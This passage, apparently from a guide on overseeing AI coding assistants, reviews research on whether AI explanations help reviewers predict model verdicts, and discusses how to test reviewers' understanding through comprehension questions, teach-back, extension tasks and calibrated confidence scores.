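In an invented example, the developer predicts the assistant's verdicts on 40 changes, studies its explanations of other changes, and then predicts the verdicts on the same 40 again. The assistant recommends approving 28 of the 40 and objects to the other 12.

| Correct predictions | Before explanations | After explanations |
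|---|---|---|
| Approvals (28) | 22 | 28 |
| Objections (12) | 4 | 2 |
| All changes (40) | 26 (65%) | 30 (75%) |

The developer's accuracy rose by 10 percentage points. But always guessing approval, the most common output, would have been right 28 times, or 70%. She started below that score and finished only five points above it, and she got worse at predicting objections. Most of what she learned is that the assistant usually approves. If approvals and objections had been equally common, with the same success rates on each, her accuracy would have risen only from 56% to 58%, and always guessing approval would have scored 50%.

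The gain measures how much the explanations helped. A developer who has used the assistant for a year might predict 90% of its verdicts both before and after seeing them, for a gain of zero. To judge the reviewer, the team should compare her final score with the score for always guessing the most common output. The team shouldn't give much weight to small differences between people, because a score from 40 predictions has a margin of error of up to 15 points either way.

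### Explanations that people liked but that rarely helped

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested five ways of explaining the decisions of two models. The participants were 32 undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics. One model classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used personal records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

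In the forward test, the students studied 16 examples with the model's predictions, then predicted its output for 16 or 32 new inputs without looking back at the examples. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the model's output for the same new inputs again. In the counterfactual test, they saw an input, the correct answer, the model's output and an altered version of the input. They predicted the model's output for the altered version, first without an explanation of the original output and then with one.

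Before seeing explanations, students predicted 63% of the outputs correctly for film reviews and 71% for income. Explanations clearly improved their accuracy in only two cases. LIME, a method that lists the words or facts that counted for and against a decision, raised accuracy by 11 points on income but by only one point on film reviews. A method that showed the most similar known example raised accuracy by 9.5 points in counterfactual tests but not in forward ones.

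Even these successes are uncertain. The paper reports 20 such comparisons, some on overlapping data, and about one in 20 would look like a success by chance. Students also saw every item twice, so a second look could account for some of the gain. But most margins of error were around ten points, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

Two of the film reviews show what a useful explanation needs. The model rated "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. Two of the methods had picked out "funny" as important, and the altered version, "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two", kept that word. With those explanations, people correctly predicted that the verdict would stay positive in five of six cases, up from three of six.

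The model also rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. A method called Anchor, which looks for a simple rule behind each decision, identified the presence of "bittersweet" as the condition for this verdict. The altered version replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", among other changes, and the model rated it negative. Anchor's rule covers only sentences that contain "bittersweet", so it could not be used to predict this change. Across all the methods, only 7 of 13 predictions for this item were correct.

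The students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system made its decision. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that these ratings predicted which explanations helped. When an explanation was rated 5 instead of 4, the estimated change in accuracy was between −3 and +5 points. A combination of four of the methods was among the best rated but didn't clearly improve prediction. A team that chooses an assistant because reviewers like its explanations may therefore not help them understand it any better.

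### Knowing something about a model without being able to predict it

Perhaps the students needed more experience with the models. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) gave 173 online workers much more. The participants predicted whether a model would classify a hotel review as genuine or fake. After each guess, they edited the review to lower the model's confidence in its verdict, and watched the verdict and confidence change as they typed. Across 30 reviews, each participant saw the model's response to about 225 different texts on average. Some also saw highlighted words as explanations on the 20 training reviews, but not on the ten test reviews.

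No kind of explanation clearly improved people's predictions of the models' verdicts. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time. One model was linear, meaning that it adds up a weight for each word, and researchers often regard such models as easy to understand. People who saw the weights correctly predicted 54.5% of its verdicts, compared with 53.1% for people who didn't. For BERT, a more complex language model, accuracy was between 55.7% and 60.5% with explanations and 57.1% without.

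The failure on the linear model probably occurred because people can't add up dozens of weights in their heads. In earlier research that Arora and colleagues cite, people could predict the output of a linear model of property prices when it used two facts about a property, but not when it used eight.

The editing task gave a different result. One group working with BERT saw lists of the words most strongly associated with each verdict, taken from a linear model trained to imitate BERT. On the test reviews, which came without explanations, this group's edits reversed 31.6% of BERT's verdicts, compared with 12.4% for people who had never seen explanations. The group had learned something about BERT, although its predictions were no better than anyone else's.

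A low prediction score is weak evidence that a reviewer knows nothing about the system. For example, a developer may know that her assistant reacts badly to missing tests, but not what it will decide about a change with no tests and a very careful description.

### When language models explain themselves

Language models can explain their own answers in sentences, which may seem easier to use than highlighted words. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) proposed judging such explanations by their "counterfactual simulatability", or how well people can use them to infer the model's answers to related questions. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too.

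Real explanations often fail this test. GPT-4 said it was hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca because most people in Morocco are Muslim and pork is uncommon there. It then said no when asked whether pork belly was hard to find in Casablanca. The explanation was sensible, but it gave readers a false idea of how GPT-4 would answer the second question.

For each explanation of an answer to a yes-or-no factual question, the researchers had language models write ten related questions. Human annotators then decided whether the explanation implied an answer to each, and the researchers dropped the questions where it didn't. The score for the rest is

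precision = questions where the model gives the implied answer / questions where the explanation implies an answer

Precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and between 81% and 84% for GPT-4. But the models answered about 76% of the original questions correctly, so a person who ignored the explanation and gave the true answer might have done nearly as well. Because Chen and colleagues didn't collect predictions made without explanations, their study can't show how much the explanations helped.

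They also asked people how plausible each explanation was, based on its facts and logic. The correlation between plausibility and precision was almost zero (about 0.02). Different people's plausibility ratings had a correlation of nearly 0.4, so people agreed to some extent on which explanations were convincing, but the convincing ones were no better as a guide to the model's other answers.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, January 2026) supplied the missing comparison. Its 28 volunteers saw a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question. They predicted GPT-4's answer to the follow-up, first without seeing its explanation of the first answer and then with it.

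Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. The paper reports this as an improvement, but the difference is about 14 correct predictions in 700 and could easily be chance. Average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models may explain themselves better.

The volunteers' notes suggest that people predicted GPT-4's next answer well when an explanation stated a criterion that also applied to the follow-up question, and badly when a persuasive detail had no bearing on that answer. For example, one explanation compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer took this to mean that GPT-4 would judge police work dangerous.

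Hong and Roth also gave the task to two language models acting as judges. The explanations raised the weaker judge's accuracy by about 30 points and the stronger one's by about 15. On the questions that people had also answered, the models' predictions matched the human ones only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

The two sets of gains aren't strictly comparable. The volunteers saw only a selection of GPT-4's explanations, while the judges' averages cover three models. The judges also had to decide whether they could infer an answer. If a refusal to guess counted as an error, explanations could have raised their scores partly by making them guess more often. Even so, someone who had tested only the model judges would have greatly overestimated how much the explanations helped people.

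### Predicting when the system will be wrong

A reviewer benefits most from predicting where the assistant will make mistakes, because those are the places she needs to check most carefully. The team can show her a change without the assistant's review and ask whether the assistant will judge it correctly. As with planted errors, the team should score catches (mistakes she predicted) separately from false alarms (correct verdicts she expected to be wrong).

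Explanations might help reviewers predict what a system will do by exposing its weaknesses. *The Illusion of Competence* (Sieker, Junker and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea with AI systems that answer questions about pictures. For half of the items, the researchers secretly gave the system a greyscale picture while participants saw the same picture in colour. They used only questions that the system answered correctly in colour and wrongly in greyscale. Eighty people saw only the answers, and another 80 also saw the system's explanations. Everyone rated the system from 1 to 5 on its overall competence and on how well it recognised colours, shapes, materials and the general scene.

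Explanations raised all the ratings of the greyscale answers, including those for colour, although the researchers had expected them to reveal the problem with colour. The average competence rating for each system was between 1.6 and 1.9 without explanations and between 1.9 and 2.2 with them. One reason may be that the systems filled in colours they had no information about. Asked what season it was in a greyscale picture, one system answered autumn and explained that the trees were green and the grass was dry.

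These ratings were still low, since participants could see that the answers were wrong. The study also made the weakness hard to discover, because everyone saw a mixture of several systems, with and without colour. A developer who uses one assistant every day is much more likely to learn its habits. Sieker and colleagues also asked participants to rate a system's ability, not to predict its next mistake. But their results are a good reason not to rely on an assistant's explanations to learn what it can't do. The developer would probably learn more from a list of flaws the assistant has missed.

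### Writing questions that require knowledge of the system

A prediction test can't measure understanding if the explanation gives away the answer. LIME explanations include the model's estimated probability for each answer, so anyone who sees the explanation of a test item can read off the model's decision. Hase and Bansal found three earlier studies that used the same items for explanation and testing. At the shop, a summary that ends with "looks ready to approve" would also give away the answer. The team should explain some changes and test the developer on others. In a counterfactual test, she can see the explanation of the original change but not of the altered one.

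This separation makes the task depend more on memory. Some of Hase and Bansal's students struggled to remember what they had learned when they had to predict. Arora and colleagues reduced the problem by giving one test review after every two training reviews.

Test questions can also be too similar to the examples. Some of the follow-up questions in the January 2026 study changed only a quantity word, such as "all" to "some". People correctly predicted 82% of GPT-4's answers to these before seeing any explanation, which left little room for explanations to help. People can do well on such questions by assuming that the answer will stay the same. Accuracy was 36%, worse than tossing a coin, on other follow-ups that overturned an assumption in the original question. A team could therefore get almost any score it liked by choosing the questions. It makes sense to choose alterations that change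 the assistant's verdict about half the time.

People also tend to predict the answer they would give themselves. The developer may see that the discount change is faulty and predict that the assistant will object because she would. If the assistant is usually right, she will score well without knowing anything about it. Hase and Bansal prevented this by making the model wrong on half of the items, so that always giving the true answer would score 50%. Arora and colleagues chose fake hotel reviews partly because people can identify them only about 60% of the time, and so can't rely much on their own judgment. A software team can't choose a task its reviewers are bad at, but it can test them on as many of the assistant's wrong verdicts as right ones. It then has to remember that the assistant makes far fewer mistakes in the ordinary queue.

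Predictions of yes-or-no verdicts are easy to score, but much of what AI systems produce is free text or code, with no single right prediction. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) uses news summaries as an example. Someone who knows that a model's summaries include the key event can predict that a summary of an article on the opening of the Paris Olympics will mention the ceremony, but can't predict the exact words.

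One solution is to ask about a particular feature of the output. The team can ask whether the agent's code for automating refunds will guard against paying a refund twice, instead of asking what code the agent will write. Chen and colleagues suggest another solution, mixing the real output with invented ones and asking people to pick out the real one. The invented outputs have to differ from the real one in the feature that matters. If they are just clumsily written, the developer can identify the agent's code by its style.

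### Why a model can't take the reviewer's place

Tests with people are slow and expensive, so researchers often use a second AI model to make the predictions. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis, trained models to predict the outputs of other models, with and without explanations in the form of highlighted words. The score is again a difference:

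gain = F1 with explanations − F1 without explanations

F1 is a measure of accuracy that accounts for both false alarms and misses. The most helpful kind of explanation raised F1 by up to 7.9 points.

Sun calls this a reliable proxy for human studies, citing earlier research that found a strong correlation between the two. But each stand-in had the same architecture as the model it was predicting and was trained on examples that included the explanations. It could pick up statistical links between highlighted words and outputs that no person would notice. The gain shows that the explanations contain information that a similar model can use, but a person might not be able to use it.

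Stand-ins may also ignore the explanations. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict text classifiers' decisions. With only a description of the task and the names of the possible answers, the stand-ins scored above 70% on several datasets. The researchers had made the classifiers wrong on half the items, so always giving the true answer would have scored 50%. To reach 70%, a stand-in had to reproduce at least 40% of a classifier's mistakes without any information about how it behaved.

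Adding explanations changed these scores only slightly. In one task, the classifier labeled short biographies as describing a dentist, a physician or a surgeon. One method explained the "dentist" category with terms such as "Dentistry" and "teeth", and another with terms such as "Scholarship" and "Professor". The stand-ins scored 71% with either method. When the researchers replaced the answer names with codes, the best "explanation" only revealed which name each code stood for. Poché and colleagues tested fairly small models that didn't reason step by step, and larger ones may make better use of explanations.

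Results with other models vary. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of their own answers raised other models' prediction accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 points. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), ordinary explanations did not help the five stand-in models. Explanations from models trained to explain their own behaviour helped the weak stand-ins but misled the strong ones, because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong. Whether an explanation passes a prediction test can therefore depend on which model does the predicting.

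Even a large gain in prediction accuracy may have little to do with the system people want to understand. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, gave a stand-in the step-by-step reasoning that a Llama model wrote while answering a question about a text. With this reasoning, the stand-in's accuracy at predicting Llama's answer to another question about the same text rose by 24 points. But the same reasoning also raised its accuracy at predicting other models' answers by an average of 18 points. So about three quarters of the gain probably came from information about the text, which would help in predicting any competent model.

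Models can do some of the work in these studies. When Chen and colleagues asked whether an explanation implied a particular answer, GPT-4 agreed with human annotators almost as often as the annotators agreed with each other. But even a model that perfectly imitated the average reader would only let us measure how useful an explanation could be. The developer may have skimmed it, misread it or forgotten it by the next day, and we can only detect that from her own predictions.

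A model standing in for the reviewer is more useful for checking the test before she takes it. If a model that has never seen the assistant's verdicts can predict most of them, the questions can mostly be answered from general knowledge of code, and the team should write new ones.

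## Asking reviewers to explain the work and change it

A developer who can predict her assistant's verdicts may still not know why the payment change is safe. To find out whether she does, the team has to test her on the change itself. Comprehension questions require the least effort and take the reviewer only a few minutes. Asking her to explain the change in her own words requires more, because a colleague has to score the answer. Having her modify the change without the AI agent is the most demanding test and could take an hour.

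Software researchers have used versions of all three for decades. In *A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants*, Qiao, Shihab and Hundhausen (2025) list four common ways to measure whether programmers understand a piece of code. Researchers ask programmers for information about the code, ask for opinions that depend on understanding it (such as a better name for a function), ask how confident the programmers are in their understanding, or have them edit the code.

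This research is more useful for its methods than for setting pass marks. In *40 Years of Designing Code Comprehension Experiments*, Wyrich and colleagues (2022) reviewed 95 such experiments from 1979 to 2019 and found that researchers rarely defined what they meant by comprehension. Most of the experiments studied what makes code easier to understand, and none studied the effects of understanding it, so they don't show what score a reviewer needs before a team can safely rely on her approval.

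### Writing comprehension questions

A good comprehension question is one that someone who understood the item could answer and a guesser could not. Many obvious questions fail this test.

| Question about the payment change | How to answer it without understanding |
|---|---|
| What does this change do? | Repeat the AI's summary |
| What is the variable that holds the reference number called? | Remember the name |
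| Can the program safely send the request again? | Say yes, since most proposed changes are sound |
| Which edit would let a customer pay twice: renaming the reference number, creating it inside the loop, or allowing five retries instead of three? | Guess, and be right one time in three |

The last question is the best of these, but it would be better if its wrong options came from mistakes people really make. For a question about why the second request is harmless, one wrong option could be that the program checks whether the first payment went through before it tries again. A reviewer who had only skimmed the code might well believe that.

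As with prediction questions, it is worth first trying these on a few colleagues who haven't seen the change, and rewriting them if the colleagues do much better than chance.

Scores also need a correction for guessing. Suppose each question has k options, and a person knows a share K of the answers and guesses blindly at the rest. Her expected score is

s = K + (1 − K)/k

which gives

K = (s − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

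A score of 70% on four-option questions corresponds to knowing about 60% of the answers and guessing the rest. If a reviewer must answer three such questions correctly before approving a change, a blind guesser will pass once in 64 attempts on average. Someone who can rule out two wrong options on each question will pass once in eight, so weak wrong options make it much easier to pass by guessing.

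People can also look the answers up. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes several pilot studies in which this happened. In one, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In another, about 25% did so despite explicit warnings, and people used it for the quiz as well as the coding. After the researchers moved to a platform that let them record screens, they saw participants scrolling between questions to find answers in code elsewhere in the quiz, so they split it over several pages. A reviewer at work usually has an AI assistant open, so the simplest protection is to ask her the questions in person.

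### Students who had an agent write their code

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, used comprehension questions to test how well people understand code that an agent wrote for them. They had 54 computer science students build a web-based variant of tic-tac-toe, played on a five-by-five board, in which each player places two symbols per turn. The students had up to 50 minutes and didn't know questions would follow.

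The researchers randomly assigned each student one of two AI tools. One was a coding agent that edited the student's files, summarised its changes and let the student accept or reject them. The other was a chatbot that couldn't see the student's code and gave only syntax help and short generic examples, so the student had to write or adapt the code. Both ran on GPT-4.1.

Students with the agent finished the game faster and met more of its requirements. Everyone then answered up to 12 multiple-choice questions about their own code, and could see only the snippets included in the questions. Six questions tested recall and six tested reasoning.

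| Type of question | Agent group | Chatbot group |
|---|---|---|
| Recall: which of these names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Recall: which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| Reasoning: what is the purpose of this snippet? | 63% | 86% |
| Reasoning: what would happen if this part changed? | 74% | 75% |

The four rows average about 67% for the agent group and 84% for the chatbot group. Balepur and colleagues report differences with a Cohen's d above 0.80, which is a large effect for less than an hour's work. A d above 0.80 means the group averages were more than 0.8 standard deviations apart. If the scores follow bell curves, a randomly chosen chatbot user would outscore a randomly chosen agent user at least 71% of the time.

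It is less clear what the effect consists of. By far the widest gap is on recognising one's own snippet, where guessing would score 50%. After correction for guessing, the agent group knew about 19% of these answers and the chatbot group about 92%. But the two snippets did the same thing, so the question tests only memory. A student who has typed a loop will recognise it even if she doesn't know why it works, and an expert who understands the whole program may forget which of two equivalent loops it contains. The agent group also had more to remember, since their main file averaged 125 lines, compared with 83 for the chatbot group.

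The questions about purpose are better evidence because people could see the snippet and didn't have to remember it. The gap on these questions was still 23 percentage points. But one of them was about how a style rule selects the parts of the page it applies to, which a web developer could answer about any page. The chatbot group had just been practising this kind of syntax, so some of their advantage may be new knowledge of web programming rather than a better understanding of their own game.

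The groups scored about the same on the counterfactual questions, which were about what would happen if the code changed. The paper suggests that these questions were too easy, or that the agent users understood how their website behaved but not the code behind it. Neither group came close to full marks, so the questions can't have been very easy. Students may instead have answered them from general knowledge. One question was what would happen if the status message's identifier changed in the page but not in the program. Anyone who knows web programming can see from the snippet that the message would stop updating, even without having written the code.

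Questions about what would change are the closest of the four to what a reviewer needs to know. On this evidence, people who let an agent write their code clearly remember less of it and are probably worse at saying what its parts are for. It is still unclear whether they are worse at working out the consequences of a change.

### Accepting edits file by file

Balepur and colleagues also looked at how students who used the agent reviewed its edits. Students who at some point accepted edits one file at a time averaged 0.777 out of 1 on the comprehension questions. Those who at some point sent the agent a new prompt without reviewing its edits, which accepted the edits automatically, averaged 0.615.

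The difference between the groups is weak evidence that a team should make its reviewers click through every file. Only seven students were in the file-by-file group and six in the automatic group, and a student could belong to both. The students also chose how to review, and the file-by-file group had scored higher on a quiz about web programming before the task (0.714 compared with 0.603). In the paper's regression, scoring ten percentage points higher on that quiz was associated with scoring about five points higher on comprehension, so background skill could account for roughly six of the 16 points between the groups. The rest may come from careful review, from the kind of person who reviews carefully, or from chance.

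Even the file-by-file group scored below the chatbot group's average, which suggests that reading an agent's edits doesn't fully replace writing code. Professional reviewers don't write the code they review, so comparing different ways of reading it would be more useful for them. A team could do this by randomly assigning its reviewers to different review screens and asking them all the same questions.

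### When an AI model writes the questions

Having an AI model write new questions for every change can save time. Balepur and colleagues needed separate questions for each student within minutes, so they wrote templates for the reasoning questions and had GPT-5.2 fill in the details from the student's code. For the recall questions, the model wrote wrong options to go with real parts of the code.

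The researchers had two students answer 12 questions without seeing the code behind them. The students got 38% right, compared with 50% expected from guessing, so the wording didn't give the answers away. The researchers also reviewed 40 of the reasoning questions that participants had answered and found that the model had marked the correct option in all of them.

These are good results, but the questions covered simple facts about a small game. There is a more serious problem if the model that wrote the work also writes the questions. Suppose the agent creates the reference number inside the retry loop and mistakenly treats this as safe. If asked to write a comprehension question, it may write "Why can't a retry charge the customer again?" with the answer "Because every request carries a reference number". A developer who defers to the agent would get this right, while one who has spotted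 the double charge would find no correct option and be marked as not understanding the work.

The model's questions are also likely to cover the same issues it accounted for when it wrote the code. If it didn't account for the provider deleting old reference numbers, its questions probably won't cover that either. The reviewer could then answer every question correctly and still miss everything the model missed.

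Using a different model helps, although models often make similar mistakes. It is safer for a person to choose the topics, drawing on the requirements and past incidents, and let a model handle the wording. Someone should also confirm the answers by running the code. One useful rule, which Balepur and colleagues gave GPT-5.2, is that the correct option must describe what the code does, even if the student intended something else.

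### Explanations in the reviewer's own words

An open question, such as "Why is it harmless to send the second payment request?", requires the reviewer to produce the answer herself, whereas a multiple-choice question lets her pick it from a list. Research on the illusion of explanatory depth suggests that trying to answer an open question may also show her a gap in her understanding that she hadn't noticed. Her answer is difficult to score fairly, though, because a fluent explanation can be wrong and a clumsy one right.

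A rubric, a list of the points that a good answer must contain, makes this easier. Someone who knows the change writes it before reading any answers. For the payment change, it could give one point for each of these:

- The provider may have taken the first payment even though its answer got lost.
- Every retry carries the same reference number, because the program creates the number before the loop.
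- The provider ignores a request whose number it has already processed.
- The protection has a limit, for example that it fails if the provider deletes the number before the last retry.

Whether the change is safe depends on the first three points together, so two out of three shouldn't count as a pass. The scorer should also record any false statements. A reviewer who makes all the right points but also wrongly says that the program checks for an earlier payment has misunderstood something, and a simple total wouldn't show it.

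As with planted errors, the scorer shouldn't know who wrote each answer. Two people should score a sample separately, and if they often disagree, the rubric is too vague. When Balepur and colleagues scored the students' games against a list of 15 rules, two of the researchers separately scored a sample of 20 games and agreed on 98% of the rules. An AI model agreed almost perfectly with one of them. Agreement on written explanations would probably be lower, because it is easier to judge whether a game alternates turns than whether a sentence expresses the right idea.

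A rubric score doesn't show whether the explanation is the developer's own. She can earn two points for explaining that every retry carries the same reference number and the provider ignores repeats, even if she copied this from the assistant's summary. Hiding the summary prevents copying, but she can still memorise the explanation beforehand and even rephrase it.

Asking for something the summary doesn't contain works better. The fourth point in the rubric does this if the summary doesn't mention any limits. A colleague can also follow up on whatever the developer says. If she says that every retry carries the same number, the colleague can ask what the provider would do if two different customers' orders carried the same number by mistake. The answer is that it would ignore the second order's payment as a repeat, and that customer would never pay.

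The team should keep the assistant's summary with the developer's answer, so the scorer can see what the developer could have copied. If the answer resembles the summary, that is a reason to ask the follow-up question, but it doesn't prove copying, since there are only a few ways to describe a reference number.

### Signatures and teach-back in medicine

Doctors and medical researchers have worked on a similar problem for much longer. Before an operation or a clinical trial, the patient signs a form confirming that she knows what it involves and agrees to it. *Understood Consent Versus Informed Consent* points out that the form records her consent but not how it was obtained. In a survey it cites, one in seven trial participants said that nobody from the research team had gone through the form with them.

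*Participants’ understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2015) combined 103 studies of what trial participants understood. About 76% understood that they could withdraw at any time, but only 52% understood randomisation, where chance decides who gets which treatment. Only 55% could name at least one risk. These shares had not risen over 30 years.

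Some of the studies questioned people months or years after they had agreed to take part, so the figures reflect forgetting as well as poor understanding. A team that wants to know whether a reviewer understood a change when she approved it should ask her the same day.

A recent Romanian study avoids this problem. Tănase, Cosoroabă and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Informed Consent*, had 275 adults read a description of an invented medical procedure and immediately answer eight questions about it. On average, people who would have signed the form scored no better or worse than those who would have refused or said it depended on the situation. The comparison is rough, because only 16 people refused and nobody was facing a real procedure, but it doesn't support the idea that people withhold their signature when they haven't understood.

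Teach-back is medicine's usual remedy. Seely, Higgs and Nigh (2022), in *Utilizing the “teach-back” method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making*, describe it as a cycle:

1. The doctor explains the procedure.
2. The doctor says something like "I want to make sure I explained correctly", which presents any failure as the doctor's own.
3. The patient says what she has understood.
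4. The doctor corrects any mistakes, explains those parts differently and asks again, until the patient gets it right.

The measured benefit of teach-back can be small. In a trial covering four kinds of operation, patients scored 71.4% on a comprehension questionnaire after a teach-back step and 68.2% without one. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but patients still got more than a quarter of the questions wrong after teach-back. Seely and colleagues describe larger benefits in other areas of medicine, such as chronic disease care.

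Teach-back also works only if people do it. Seely and colleagues cite a study in which trainee doctors believed they used it 60% of the time but actually used it 2.5% of the time. After training, they used it 53% of the time. *An evaluation of the process of informed consent* reports that 88% of research staff said they confirm participants' understanding, mostly by asking whether there are any questions. In an earlier analysis of 82 recorded consent discussions, nobody confirmed understanding in almost 83% of them. A software team that requires reviewers to "discuss" important changes should expect a similar gap between what reviewers report and what they do, so it should keep a record of their answers.

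Some researchers make the check compulsory. In *The advance care planning PREPARE study among older Veterans*, staff repeat the explanation and the questions until the patient answers everything correctly, and a patient who fails three times can't join the study. A team could do the same for payment changes, and pass a change to another reviewer if the first one keeps failing. Each attempt would need a new question, because a reviewer who has just heard the right answer can repeat it.

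The sentence about the doctor's own explanation would also suit code review when a team wants to know whether an AI's summary is clear. If the team is instead deciding who may approve payment code, it should tell the reviewer that it is testing her.

### Changing the work without the agent

In an extension task, the reviewer has to make the code do something new. This is harder to pass by repeating an explanation, because the new behaviour has to work.

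Suppose the payment provider announces that it will delete each reference number 25 seconds after first receiving it, and the developer has to make sure the program still doesn't charge customers twice. The retries go out 10, 20 and 30 seconds after the first request, so the last one could now arrive after the provider has deleted the number and charge the customer again. The simplest solution is to drop the last retry. A developer who misunderstands what the number does might instead create a new number after 25 seconds, which looks tidy but causes the double charge.

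To score the task, the team needs a test that the developer can't see. The test should drop the provider's first answer, delete the number on schedule, count the charges and check that the old behaviour still works. As in any alteration test, the developer should say what her edit will do before she runs it. She can look up syntax, because forgetting a command shows very little about whether she understands the change.

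Balepur and colleagues gave their students a task of this kind. The students had 20 minutes to add a new way to win, colour the two players' symbols and add a reset button. They could all use only the syntax chatbot, and those who had used the agent got five minutes to practise with the chatbot first. The agent users did about as well as the chatbot group, even though they understood their code less well.

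The paper explains this with a statistical model that splits the agent's effect into separate routes. Students who had used the agent started the extension task with a more complete game, which added about 18 percentage points to their result on the task. Their lower comprehension took away about 20 points. These two effects nearly cancel out, and a further difference of about 6 points that neither explains leaves the agent group about 4 points ahead. That estimate is very uncertain, since the data are consistent with anything from 16 points behind to 24 points ahead.

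Scores depended heavily on the starting code. A student automatically failed the rules about coloured symbols if her game didn't yet let players take turns, however well she understood her code. The 20-point loss from lower comprehension is less secure, because the researchers could randomly assign the tools but not comprehension. Students who understand more of their code are probably better programmers in other ways too, and a 12-question background quiz measures only part of that.

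If a team compares reviewers by their extension scores, it should give them all the same starting code. Otherwise a developer could score well because the agent left her an excellent program, and her score would reflect the agent's work more than hers. This is easy to arrange in review, where several people can work from separate copies of the same change.

Good starting code can also make a task too easy. Some of the students said clear comments and well-named functions made it easy to find where to add new features, though one added that everything was still much harder to understand because they hadn't fully reviewed the code. A task that only requires finding the right place, such as changing the number of retries from three to two, would also be too easy.

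### Understanding a change and learning a skill

An extension task also depends on general programming skill, so a low score could mean that the developer doesn't understand the change or that she isn't good at this kind of programming. Understanding a change is also different from learning from it. A developer who has worked with reference numbers for ten years can understand the payment change perfectly and learn nothing, while a newcomer may learn a lot about payments from reviewing it and still misread the loop.

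To study learning, Shen and Tamkin had 52 people, most of them professional or freelance programmers, complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. None of the participants had used Trio before, and half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz on Trio without AI. The researchers had registered their scoring rubric in advance, and they left out questions that required writing code so that small syntax errors wouldn't affect the results.

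The AI group averaged 4.15 points lower than the group without AI, out of a possible 27. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports averages of 50% and 67%, a gap of 17 percentage points, although 4.15 out of 27 is closer to 15. Cohen's d was 0.74, so a randomly chosen person from the group without AI would outscore one from the AI group about 70% of the time. The AI group wasn't clearly faster either. Anthropic sells AI coding tools and had no commercial reason to want this result, which makes it somewhat more credible.

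The gap was widest on questions about finding errors and narrowest on questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin suggest that people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them, while both groups got some practice at reading. The registered plan didn't include this breakdown. If it holds up, it is bad news for review, where the main purpose of reading code is to find errors.

Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Four people had it write everything and averaged 39%. Two others also had it write the code but then asked it questions about the code, and they averaged 86%. With groups this small, one unusual person could produce much of the difference, and people chose for themselves how to work.

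Other trials have had mixed results on whether AI harms learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes one with 211 people in which access to an assistant raised later scores without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. In another set of trials, with 1,222 participants, assistance lowered later performance by about 0.42. In both, people who asked for explanations or hints did better afterwards than those who asked for finished text or solutions. This fits Shen and Tamkin's pattern, but here too people chose how to use the AI.

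The online shop could use a quiz like Shen and Tamkin's to find out whether its developers are still learning how payment systems work, which affects how well they will review next year's changes. The quiz wouldn't show whether the developer understood the change she approved this morning. To find that out, someone has to ask her about this loop, preferably before the change goes live.

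## Checking whether a reviewer's confidence follows correctness

The developer may be almost certain that one payment change is safe and only 60% sure about the next. If she approves both, the log shows two identical approvals. A team can capture the difference by asking her, with each verdict, for the probability that the change is safe. Unlike a rating of how well she understands a change, a set of these probabilities can be checked against which changes turn out to have flaws. If a third of the changes she rated 95% likely to be safe contain flaws, she knows less about them than she thinks.

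The question should have an answer that someone can later establish, such as "How likely is it, from 0 to 100%, that this change never charges a customer twice?" The team knows which errors it planted, and an expert can re-check a sample of the other changes. A question like "How confident do you feel about this change?" gives them nothing to check. The developer should give her number with the verdict, before anyone tells her the result.

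### The Brier score

The usual way to score such probabilities comes from weather forecasting. The Brier score is the average squared distance between the stated probability and the truth:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ(p − y)²

Here n is the number of items, p is the stated probability that an item is sound, and y is 1 if the item is sound and 0 if it isn't. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 1. Someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

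The squaring gives the reviewer a reason to be honest. Suppose she believes a change has a 70% chance of being sound. If she says so, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If she claims to be certain, it is 0.7 × 0² + 0.3 × 1² = 0.30, which is worse. Without the squares, the honest answer would have an expected score of 0.42 and the false certainty 0.30, so she would do better to exaggerate. Statisticians call a scoring rule "strictly proper" if stating the true probability always gives a better expected score than any other answer.

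A single Brier score mixes several things. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, split it into three parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + base uncertainty

Base uncertainty is the score a reviewer would get by giving every item the same probability, equal to the overall share of sound items. If that share is r, base uncertainty is r(1 − r), so it doesn't depend on the reviewer. To find the other two parts, the team corrects the reviewer's probabilities using her own record. If only half of the items she rated 80% likely to be sound were sound, each of those 80% answers becomes 50%. Miscalibration is how much this correction improves her score. Discrimination is how much better the corrected score is than base uncertainty.

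### Perfect calibration without understanding

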